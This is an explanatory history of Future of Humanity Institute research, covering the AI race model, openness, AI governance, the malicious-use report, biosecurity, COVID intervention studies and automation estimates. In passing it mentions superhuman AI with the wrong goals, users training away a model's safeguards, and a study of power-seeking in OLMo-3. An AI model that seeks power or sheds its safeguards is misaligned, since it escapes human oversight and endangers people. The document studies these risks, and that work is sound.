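*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects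 who wins more than skipping precautions does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so

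*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
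| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it can keep its safety level no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, set at 1, that leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40 per cent.

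There are exceptions to the other patterns. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four others. If *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams are safer knowing both capabilities (a 42 per cent risk) than knowing only their own (56 per cent).

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. They were less sure about secrecy, since it can also destroy the trust on which agreements depend.

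Readers in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some safety just to be useful, and that the model has no government regulator. Later experience supports the first objection. Training on human feedback made chatbots both better behaved and easier to sell, so at least some safety work helps a company compete. The model also assumes a single finish line and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real companies release one system after another and can learn from accidents, which should make them safer than the model implies. But they may also underestimate the danger, which would make them less safe. The percentages are therefore no guide to the actual risk. The finding about enmity seems the most useful, because it holds however much the teams know.

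### Should AI research be open?

OpenAI launched in 2015 with openness as part of its identity. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety were divided on this.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that almost any kind of openness was good in the near term, since software costs little to copy and many people can benefit from it. He worried about the period just before superintelligence. If every developer has the same code and ideas, the race will be close. If the leading team needs six months to build and test its safety controls once the rest of its AI works, it can take that time with a year's lead, but with a month's lead it could do so only by letting a less careful team overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe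 version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Openness would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom accepted this advantage but doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same code might share the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species. He couldn't tell whether openness would help or hurt those who already have power. Sharing ideas favours rich companies and governments if computing power is the scarce input, but if one last insight is missing, sharing gives a small group a better chance of finding it.

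He therefore treated different kinds of openness separately. Developers should share safety techniques, and openness about their goals and governance is generally welcome. Publishing code and science is riskier near the end of the race than at the start. A developer could start out open and become closed later, as OpenAI largely did, so early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits.

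Today's dispute is mostly about publishing model weights. Bostrom expected that once everyone had the same algorithms, computing power and data would determine who led. Publishing weights gives others the result of that computing, but not the means to train the next model. It therefore spreads existing abilities widely but does less to help rivals take the lead. If open models stay well behind the best closed ones, the leaders can still pause without immediately losing their lead, and the larger worry is misuse, because users can train away a model's safeguards.

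Supporters of open weights can also cite Bostrom, who thought outsiders might help safety research more than they help capabilities, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. The study of power-seeking in OLMo-3, for example, was possible because the model's developer had released versions from several stages of training.

### Dafoe's programme and research agenda

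The policy work was funded before it had a permanent team. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and industry. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and came to Oxford the next year to lead the Governance of AI Program. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy".

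Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or science within 6 to 24 months. It doesn't know which will come first or how to make them safe. The AI governance problem is to prepare for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Dafoe divided the research into three parts, which he compared to the work of planning a new city:

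- **The technical landscape** covers what AI could do, how soon, and how much safety will cost. For the city, this would mean studying the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics** covers the conflicting aims of companies, governments and the public, and how they might cooperate. A city has developers, residents and businesses who want different things.
- **AI ideal governance** asks what institutions people would build if they could agree. This is the city's master plan.

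The technical part explains why progress might be sudden. Suppose progress equals the lowest of three inputs, such as ideas, data and computing power. If their levels are 0, 1 and 1, progress is 0, and a single breakthrough in ideas raises it to 1. Governments watching only the results would have no warning.

Dafoe's agenda listed four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. It could give dictators surveillance and weapons that make their rule permanent, or tempt a great power to start a war before a rival gets too far ahead. Companies or countries in a race could build superhuman systems with the wrong goals. Even without these, constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value to keep up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was mostly about systems with the wrong goals, so the agenda gave political scientists, economists and lawyers far more to work on. Dafoe deliberately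 set no priorities among its many questions because he wanted researchers to specialise.

### Misuse, China, windfalls and the bomb

The programme's best-known early publication was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at the institute. Sandberg traces it to a workshop the institute organised. Its 26 authors considered how attackers might use AI over the following five years against computers, physical targets and political systems. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and to make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

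The report illustrated its reasoning with phishing. A criminal could send the same clumsy email to a million people, or research one victim and write a convincing message. Software that does the research and writing would let the criminal send a convincing message to each of the million. The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider misuse before publishing, and that the field learn from computer security. It relied on expert judgement and invented scenarios, so it could not estimate how often such attacks would happen. But it was right about phishing, because language models can now write fluent, personal messages for almost nothing.

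Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) used Chinese-language sources to compare China with the United States on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. Ding's index gave China 17 points and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data. He also disputed the ideas that Beijing directs all Chinese AI and that nobody in China discusses AI ethics. The scores depend heavily on the choice of measures and are long out of date, but at the time the report was useful evidence against exaggerated fears of a Chinese lead. Such fears matter because, in the race model, a team that thinks it is behind will take more risks.

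Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and the clause takes nothing from the first $100 billion of annual profit, 1 per cent of the next $900 billion, and 20 per cent of anything from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion would owe $9 billion plus $200 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

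The promise costs little today because any one company is unlikely to make such profits. It could also reduce enmity in the race model's sense, since the losers would share in the winner's success. However, a company that rich might move its profits elsewhere or refuse to pay, and few governments could easily force it to pay. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 with a similar aim, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

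Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority with powers of inspection. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the system worked, the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. In a 2021 annual report, Garfinkel summarised their conclusion that even radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". Elsewhere, Dafoe warned that lessons from such cases may not apply well to AI, which involves different countries, private companies and broader interests.

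### Leaving Oxford

The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* says it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's status at the university depended on his appointment. The announcement adds that the staff had already considered a nonprofit because its administrative costs would be much lower, and that most of their research community worked outside Oxford. The accounts are compatible, since the job offer explains the timing and the bureaucracy explains why the staff preferred independence to finding another director within the university.

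A reader of the announcement objected that an employee of DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, would help lead research on how to regulate companies like Google. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from related decisions, and that no single sector (industry, government or academia) would have a majority on the board. When GovAI relaunched, Dafoe was its president and an adviser, and Ben Garfinkel was acting director.

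Garfinkel reported that independence from the university had made it easier for GovAI to hire, raise money and start new programmes. GovAI raised $3.8 million during the move. Open Philanthropy, which had also been the institute's main funder, gave GovAI about $2.5 million over two years for research and training.

GovAI now concentrates on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. It lists its main subjects as how developers can act responsibly, how governments can regulate them, what countries can do together, and how access to computing power affects the outcome. It also trains people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its largest group of year-long visitors so far, a new London office, and plans for a bigger presence in Washington in 2026. Another group of fellows worked at GovAI from January to April 2026, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

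The Oxford Martin School, which paid for the institute's first years, now houses its own AI governance group, AIGI. AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* lists a staff member who also works for GovAI.

### How far did the influence reach?

People's careers are the best evidence of influence. Brundage moved to OpenAI in 2018. The next year, he, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all co-written the malicious use report, helped write OpenAI's announcement that it would hold back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Clark and Amodei were already at OpenAI when the report appeared, so its ideas may have come partly from the company.

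The institute's clearest link to company safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous, is at Google DeepMind. Dafoe and two others wrote the post that introduced its framework in May 2024. The link to Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark helped to found, is weaker, and any influence on its framework is only presumed. Dafoe's agenda thanks Amodei in particular, but when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it credited another group, ARC Evals (now METR), with key insights.

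The UK's AI Security Institute has closer ties to GovAI than any other government body. Jade Leung, who belonged to the Oxford programme at its launch, became the institute's chief technology officer. GovAI's 2025 report lists the institute and the US Senate among the places where former participants now work. Britain might still have set up such a body without the Oxford programme.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, is also linked to the institute through people. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy at its relaunch, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that its director, Christoph Winter, gave the European AI Office legal advice on the code. Winter's connection is more distant, through a research agenda he wrote in 2021 with several of GovAI's affiliates.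 A link between the institute's research and recent American state laws on advanced AI is plausible but only presumed.

GovAI also claims that Dafoe's 2018 agenda helped to define the field. The field has grown, and *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review published by LawAI, set out to "disentangle and consolidate" work that had become hard to follow. But law schools, computer scientists and civil rights groups had been studying how to regulate algorithms before 2017. The institute's more distinctive contribution was to make it possible to build a career studying extreme risks from future systems.

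### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of that focus, such as the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does, including discrimination, exploitation of workers and the use of people's work without permission. They also say such talk benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful and directing regulation towards systems that don't exist yet.

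Dafoe had given three reasons in 2018 for focusing on extreme risks: they often need early preparation, markets are less likely to deal with them, and he was writing for people who already gave them priority. He said he was not claiming that they were the most important risks or even very probable. His agenda also covered inequality, unemployment and surveillance. GovAI now argues that many of AI's risks have overlapping solutions.

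They sometimes do. Requiring companies to test their models and report accidents could reveal both biased and dangerous systems. But a rule that applies only to the few most powerful models doesn't help someone who is wrongly refused a loan by a simple program.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make them less concerned about its immediate harms. This is some evidence against the claim of distraction among the public. It doesn't show what donors, ministers and young researchers would otherwise have spent their time and money on, which are more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

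## What did the biosecurity group do before and during COVID-19?

Before COVID-19, the institute's biosecurity group mostly studied how engineered organisms might accidentally or deliberately cause a catastrophe, and what governments could do about it. During the pandemic the group worked on COVID-19, but the institute's best-known research on the disease came largely from a separate project that a few researchers improvised in early 2020.

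Piers Millett had worked for the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson had trained as doctors. Andrew Snyder-Beattie also worked on the institute's estimates of natural extinction risk. According to Sandberg, the group often dealt with policymakers, law enforcement and biotechnology enthusiasts.

The group thought engineered pandemics were a greater long-term danger than natural ones, a view later reflected in Ord's estimates. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted that state weapons programmes had a long record of designing agents not seen in nature. They found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but thought deterrence might one day give a state a reason to build one. Their rough estimates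 suggested reducing the risk of extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, even on cautious assumptions. That result depends on counting benefits to future generations, as *Astronomical Waste* does.

### When should biologists keep quiet?

A discovery that helps scientists develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that security rules still focused on dangerous materials even though knowledge was becoming the greater concern. They thought both openness and secrecy could backfire.

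In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse numbers reported that an altered mouse virus killed even vaccinated animals. The virus is related to smallpox, so some experts thought the paper should not have been published. The Australian government judged publication safer, because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without expecting the result. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs.

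In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

Lewis and colleagues advised researchers to consider the danger before starting an experiment, because a public argument about suppressing a finished result shows attackers which work experts fear most. They said researchers should then ask how much the result would help well-meaning and malicious people, given what is already public, and treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason for caution. They also recommended releasing the information in whatever way most favours defenders, for example by checking who receives it.

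On this reasoning, the toxin could be used as a terror weapon but not to cause a global catastrophe, so wider sharing was probably right. An altered smallpox virus could threaten civilisation, so the case for publishing would have to be much stronger. The advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because scientists build careers on published papers, and the person who decides whether a result is too dangerous to publish is often the one who would get credit for it.

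*Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, reports that World Health Organization guidance now treats the risk from published information as one of three kinds of biological risk, alongside accidents and deliberate misuse. The group may have contributed to this classification, but American scientific advisers had been debating research that posed this risk since at least 2004.

### States or lone attackers?

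Sandberg and Nelson asked in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones posed the greater biological threat. In their model, an actor must succeed at every step between forming an intention and causing an event. With *N* independent steps and a chance *p* of success at each, the chance of completing them all is *p*ᴺ. Powerful actors have a higher *p*, but there are far fewer of them.

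Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state programme has a 90 per cent chance at each step, while 10,000 individuals have a 10 per cent chance each. If they all tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps needed | One state programme | 10,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 |

With six steps, the state is about 50 times as likely to be the source as all the individuals together, but with four, the individuals are more likely. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern using a continuous range of actors. The most likely culprit is powerful, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

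They also found that the hardest step matters most. If one of four steps gave each individual only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of successes would fall from 1 to 0.01. Governments can therefore greatly reduce the danger by keeping one step difficult and hard to bypass, which is one argument for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The model can't show how likely an attack is, because nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

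Researchers still disagree about how hard the hardest step is. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, written while he was affiliated with the institute, Montague (2023) argues that only a well-funded group that intended harm could produce an agent with global consequences. He would rather intelligence agencies looked for such groups than regulators restricted large numbers of biologists. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts more weight on poorly funded attackers, because AI might make biological weapons much more accessible. It favours DNA screening, safeguards on AI models and more intelligence work.

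### Tracing organisms and counting accidents

In 2020 Lewis and others, including Dafoe and Leung from the governance programme, argued for tracing engineered organisms to the laboratories that made them. Software can compare an organism's genetic sequence with earlier designs and suggest who built it. A state that expected investigators to identify it would have less reason to attack in secret, and a country under false suspicion could clear its name. Investigators could also find the source of an accident sooner.

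The method would not deter attackers who wanted the world to know what they had done. It would also make mistakes. A tool that identified the right laboratory 70 per cent of the time would help investigators decide where to look first, but it would be far too unreliable to justify retaliation.

Accidents are better documented than attacks. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents in which people's decisions or mistakes led to exposure to, or infection with, a highly infectious agent. The dataset includes deliberate exposures, and an exposed worker doesn't necessarily infect anyone else, so Sandberg's description of it as a record of escapes from laboratories is too narrow.

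The incidents average fewer than two a year worldwide, which is surely below the true rate. Canada requires laboratories to report incidents, and Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues counted 361 confirmed exposures there between 2016 and 2022, or about 52 a year (*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, 2024). The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Canadian figures include many organisms that are less dangerous, but they suggest that a list may miss many incidents when reporting is not required. The worldwide dataset shows that serious accidents happen, but it can't show whether one caused COVID-19.

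### Which COVID restrictions worked?

In early 2020 the biosecurity group warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Governments soon closed schools and businesses, knowing little about how much each measure helped. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effects of these measures by comparing 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, that had introduced different measures at different times. The team included researchers from the institute and elsewhere.

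They wanted to know how much each measure reduced the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people that one infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when *R* is below 1. Their model worked backwards from reported cases and deaths. On average, positive tests came about 11 days after infection and deaths about 22 days after, so the reports showed how quickly infections had been growing earlier. The model used that growth to estimate *R* for each day, then related it to the restrictions in force.

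The model assumed that each measure multiplies *R* by some factor, which can vary between countries. It was Bayesian, meaning that it started with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and revised them to fit the data. Two researchers independently recorded when each country's restrictions began. The analysis ran from 22 January to 30 May 2020, but stopped earlier in any country that lifted a measure. These were the estimated reductions in *R*:

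| Measure | Median reduction | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
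| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The intervals are wide partly because they include differences between countries. A negative figure means transmission might have risen. All the measures together reduced *R* by 77 per cent, with an interval of 67 to 85 per cent.

Without restrictions, *R* averaged 3.3. Closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to 10 people would have brought it to about

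3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 = 0.97,

so some countries could probably have stopped the epidemic growing without ordering people to stay at home. The 13 per cent figure doesn't mean that lockdowns barely worked. Countries that issued stay-at-home orders nearly always had the other measures too, and the figure is only what the order added. Studies that counted the whole package as a "lockdown" found a large effect.

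### How far can the estimates be trusted?

Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 conditions, for example leaving out countries, using only deaths or only cases, and changing the assumed delays. The median effect stayed above 35 per cent in 96 per cent of these tests for closing schools and universities, and in 99 per cent for the 10-person limit. The added effect of a stay-at-home order was below 17.5 per cent in 96 per cent of the tests. The model also made reasonable forecasts for countries whose data it had not used.

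These checks can't rule out confounding. Many people became more careful in March 2020 whatever their government did, and if they did so just as schools closed, the model's estimate for school closures could include the effect of that caution. Closing schools may also have frightened people into staying at home. Brauner and colleagues tested for hidden causes by removing known measures from the analysis one at a time and by adding others from a different dataset. The results changed little, but this is reassuring only if the hidden causes behaved roughly like the measures they tested. They acknowledged that the checks could not provide certainty. They also could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because nearly every country closed both at about the same time.

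*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, a similar study by another team, reanalysed the original study's data with its own model. It found generally smaller effects but ranked the measures in much the same order. The ranking therefore deserves more confidence than the percentages, although both analyses could be confounded in the same way because they used the same data.

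Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues later used regional data to study Europe's second wave in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (2021). They found that closing businesses and schools and banning gatherings still reduced transmission, but by less than in the first wave, so estimates from the first wave had quickly gone out of date. They thought this was probably because distancing and other precautions had already made these places safer, so closing them achieved less.

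Sandberg calls the first-wave study one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of the journal *Science*. Jan Kulveit, a co-author, says it was among the ten most discussed by Altmetric score, which measures attention online and in the news rather than how often scientists cite a paper.

### The Epidemic Forecasting project

The study grew out of Epidemic Forecasting, a project that Jan Kulveit started with colleagues from the institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism community. He expected official modellers to neglect poorer countries and to give politicians forecasts they could not use. Kulveit's *What we tried* describes a public website that showed what might happen in most countries under weak, strong or no restrictions. Skilled forecasters estimated uncertain figures, such as the true number of infections, in a few countries. The team used simple models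 to extend these estimates to other countries, then fed them into a large epidemic model.

According to Sandberg, the site reached 10,000 users a day. The team advised regional governments in Pakistan, joined a modelling group run by Africa's public health agency, and turned down the health ministry of a country with over 100 million people because the team had too few staff. It also helped a vaccine manufacturer predict where infections would be common enough to test a vaccine quickly. Kulveit concedes that the predictions made little difference because COVID was common almost everywhere. Confidentiality prevents him from giving much evidence of what the governments did with the team's advice.

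The researchers had also wanted to weigh the benefits of restrictions against the hardship they caused. Their first draft of the *Science* paper included a survey asking people how much they would dislike each measure, such as two weeks without bars or two months of compulsory masks. According to *How we failed* (2022), which Kulveit wrote with Gavin Leech, they removed the survey because it gave reviewers too much to object to. The published paper showed which measures reduced transmission most, but not which were worth the hardship.

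In June 2020 the team planned forecasts that might have warned Western countries of a second wave about three months ahead. A funder outside effective altruism offered $100,000. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. But Kulveit and Leech say the money was for forecasters, and that Oxford could not contract them in time. They also blame the funder, which would not pay a charity instead without long vetting, and effective altruist donors, who declined to fund the work.

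### From the institute to government

Ord, Lewis, Nelson and Millett helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Sandberg notes that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Lewis and Nelson were also invited to present to Parliament, and several of the institute's junior researchers spent time working in government.

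One of the report's proposals was to screen all orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. Britain published a new Biological Security Strategy in 2023 and voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The group probably helped to keep officials aware of the idea. But DNA companies had formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders, and after COVID-19 ministers knew without the group's advice that pandemics were dangerous.

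The group's members now have more direct influence than they had at Oxford. Millett became executive director of IBBIS, a Geneva organisation launched in 2024 that develops tools and standards for DNA screening. Snyder-Beattie went on to lead biosecurity grant-making at Open Philanthropy. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks Lewis, Nelson and Manheim, so former members still advise the institute's other offshoots.

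Nelson joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that AI companies worry too much about a lone terrorist making a virus and too little about states and organised groups. Their argument fits the main result of Nelson's model with Sandberg. But the model also implies that lone attackers become the larger threat if technology removes enough of the steps, so the companies' priorities could still be right if AI does that.

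## How did the institute work, and did its methods produce its results?

The institute hired curious people with broad interests, gave them few duties besides research, and offered only a minority of them a second contract. Former members credit much of its success to this way of working. The approach probably helped, but Bostrom had some of the institute's best-known ideas before the institute existed. Its impatience with routine also damaged its relations with the university.

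### Daily work

To fill the institute's first posts, Bostrom looked for people who could work on questions with no established method, and he preferred those who knew several fields. According to Ough, he thought of them as jewels and wanted the institute to be a setting where they could shine with as few distractions as possible. They had no teaching duties, but at first they felt pressure to publish conventional papers. That pressure eased over time, and later funders asked for less in return.

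Staff held few planning meetings and met mostly to discuss ideas or present research. From about 2011, whiteboards lined most of the walls of their main room, which they called the "whiteboard panopticon". They used the boards to sketch possible solutions to AI safety, and to try to work out how an interstellar war might go or what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. Interesting notes stayed up for days or weeks. On another board, Bostrom kept a score for the institute, which rose over the years and fell after setbacks, but he would not explain how he calculated it.

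Contracts usually lasted two or three years. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let the institute risk hiring people who might not work out. Sandberg guesses that about 30 per cent of the people it hired were offered an extension. He doesn't say whether this counts people on schemes with a fixed two-year term, so the figure may exaggerate how often the institute was dissatisfied. He thinks short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists. Short contracts presumably also deterred people with a family to support or a permanent job to give up.

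The staff also tried to hand topics on to others. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse, where researchers would start on a neglected topic, show that progress was possible and attract others to it before moving on. The clearest example is the AI governance team, which became a separate organisation.

### When funders chose the question

Between 2005 and 2016, the Martin School provided 60 per cent of the institute's funding, the reinsurer Amlin 20 per cent and private donors the rest. With so few funders, the institute's researchers could not always choose their own questions.

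The insurer Amlin brought the institute a problem from its own industry, where many companies use the same few computer models to estimate what a hurricane or earthquake might cost them. If ten insurers each have a 1 in 20 chance of relying on a model that badly underestimates their losses, all ten will be wrong about once in 10 trillion cases when their errors are independent, but once in 20 when they share one model. Leader's Edge (2015), an insurance trade magazine, quotes an Amlin manager who compared this with the American subprime mortgage crisis, when a whole market had trusted models that underestimated defaults.

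Thirty academics and practitioners contributed to the white paper described in the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). The white paper covered errors in data and models, the effects of regulation and competition, and the danger that staff would follow a model on "autopilot". Sandberg pointed out in a piece for the Oxford Martin School that feedback on such models is poor, and that somebody whose job is to predict rare disasters can have a successful career just because none happens. He suggested that insurers start with a scorecard that compares their own modelling with an ideal process.

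According to MS Amlin's *Computer models*, Sandberg had known nothing about insurance until a couple of years earlier. The project overlapped with his work on what happens when a risk calculation is itself wrong, and Ough reports that he found it fascinating. But Sandberg himself called it "not a natural fit", and the institute later passed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford group, the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

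The Martin School's funding had a looser brief. In 2011 it paid for a programme on the effects of future technology, which unexpectedly led to one of the most cited estimates in the debate about automation. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation.

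### What the 47 per cent meant

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, explain how Frey and Osborne reached the figure:

1. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations, if enough data were available. They answered yes for 37.
2. They fitted a statistical model that related these answers to nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They had chosen the features to represent what machines found hard.
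3. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be fully automated.
4. They counted everybody who worked in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7.

"The Future of Employment" classed occupations as high risk if their estimated probability of automation was above 0.7. Suppose an economy has three occupations with 100 workers each, and probabilities of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.65. The method puts 200 of the 300 workers, or 67 per cent, at high risk. If the middle probability fell to 0.69, the figure would drop to 33 per cent. In the study itself, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the initial judgements about 70 occupations probably mattered more than the choice of cut-off.

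Coelli and Borland criticise those judgements. The experts seem to have had little information beyond short job descriptions, and they labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although much of that work involves interpreting records and interviewing staff. This example is weaker now that language models can interpret documents, but the criticism was fair given the technology of 2013.

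The 47 per cent was an estimate of what technology could do over an unspecified number of years. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, which also depends on wages, laws and whether employers want the machines. But many people read it as a forecast. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) criticised it as one, citing weak productivity growth since 2013. Frey and Osborne were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because they also wrote that computers would probably replace workers in the high-risk occupations "relatively soon".

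The ranking of occupations is easier to test than the total. Coelli and Borland found that the ranking did not help explain which American occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018, after accounting for how routine and how manual the work was. Economists were already using that simpler classification. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, looked at 2019 to 2024 and found that employment did worse in high- and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. This roughly fits the ranking, but the pandemic also hit many low-paid service jobs in those years.

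Frey and Osborne were less accurate in predicting which work would remain hard to automate. Broady and colleagues note that writing, editing and programming, which had looked relatively safe, are now among the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Frey and Osborne had re-examined whether they underestimated automation's near-term effects.

The study still had a large influence. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work*, other researchers had cited it more than 22,500 times by October 2026. White House economists used its method to estimate that 83 per cent of American jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of those paying over $40. The work continued in a separate Martin School programme from 2015, making it another project that began at the institute and moved elsewhere.

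### The Research Scholars Programme

By 2018 the institute had money to hire but was often disappointed by its applicants. Sandberg recalls that many had narrow interests and little wish to connect their research with anyone else's. The institute set up the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, to train the generalists it could not find. In the call for applicants, quoted in *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, the institute asked whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us.

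The Future of Humanity Institute paid its research scholars a salary for two years and left them most of their time for their own projects. According to its *Research Scholars Programme*, they could take on a supervised six-week project four times a year, and in the second year they spent three to six months on a larger one. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and chose an advisory board to review progress every quarter. Research did not have to be their main activity, and some scholars ran summer schools, built forecasting software or advised governments, including Mexico's on its AI strategy.

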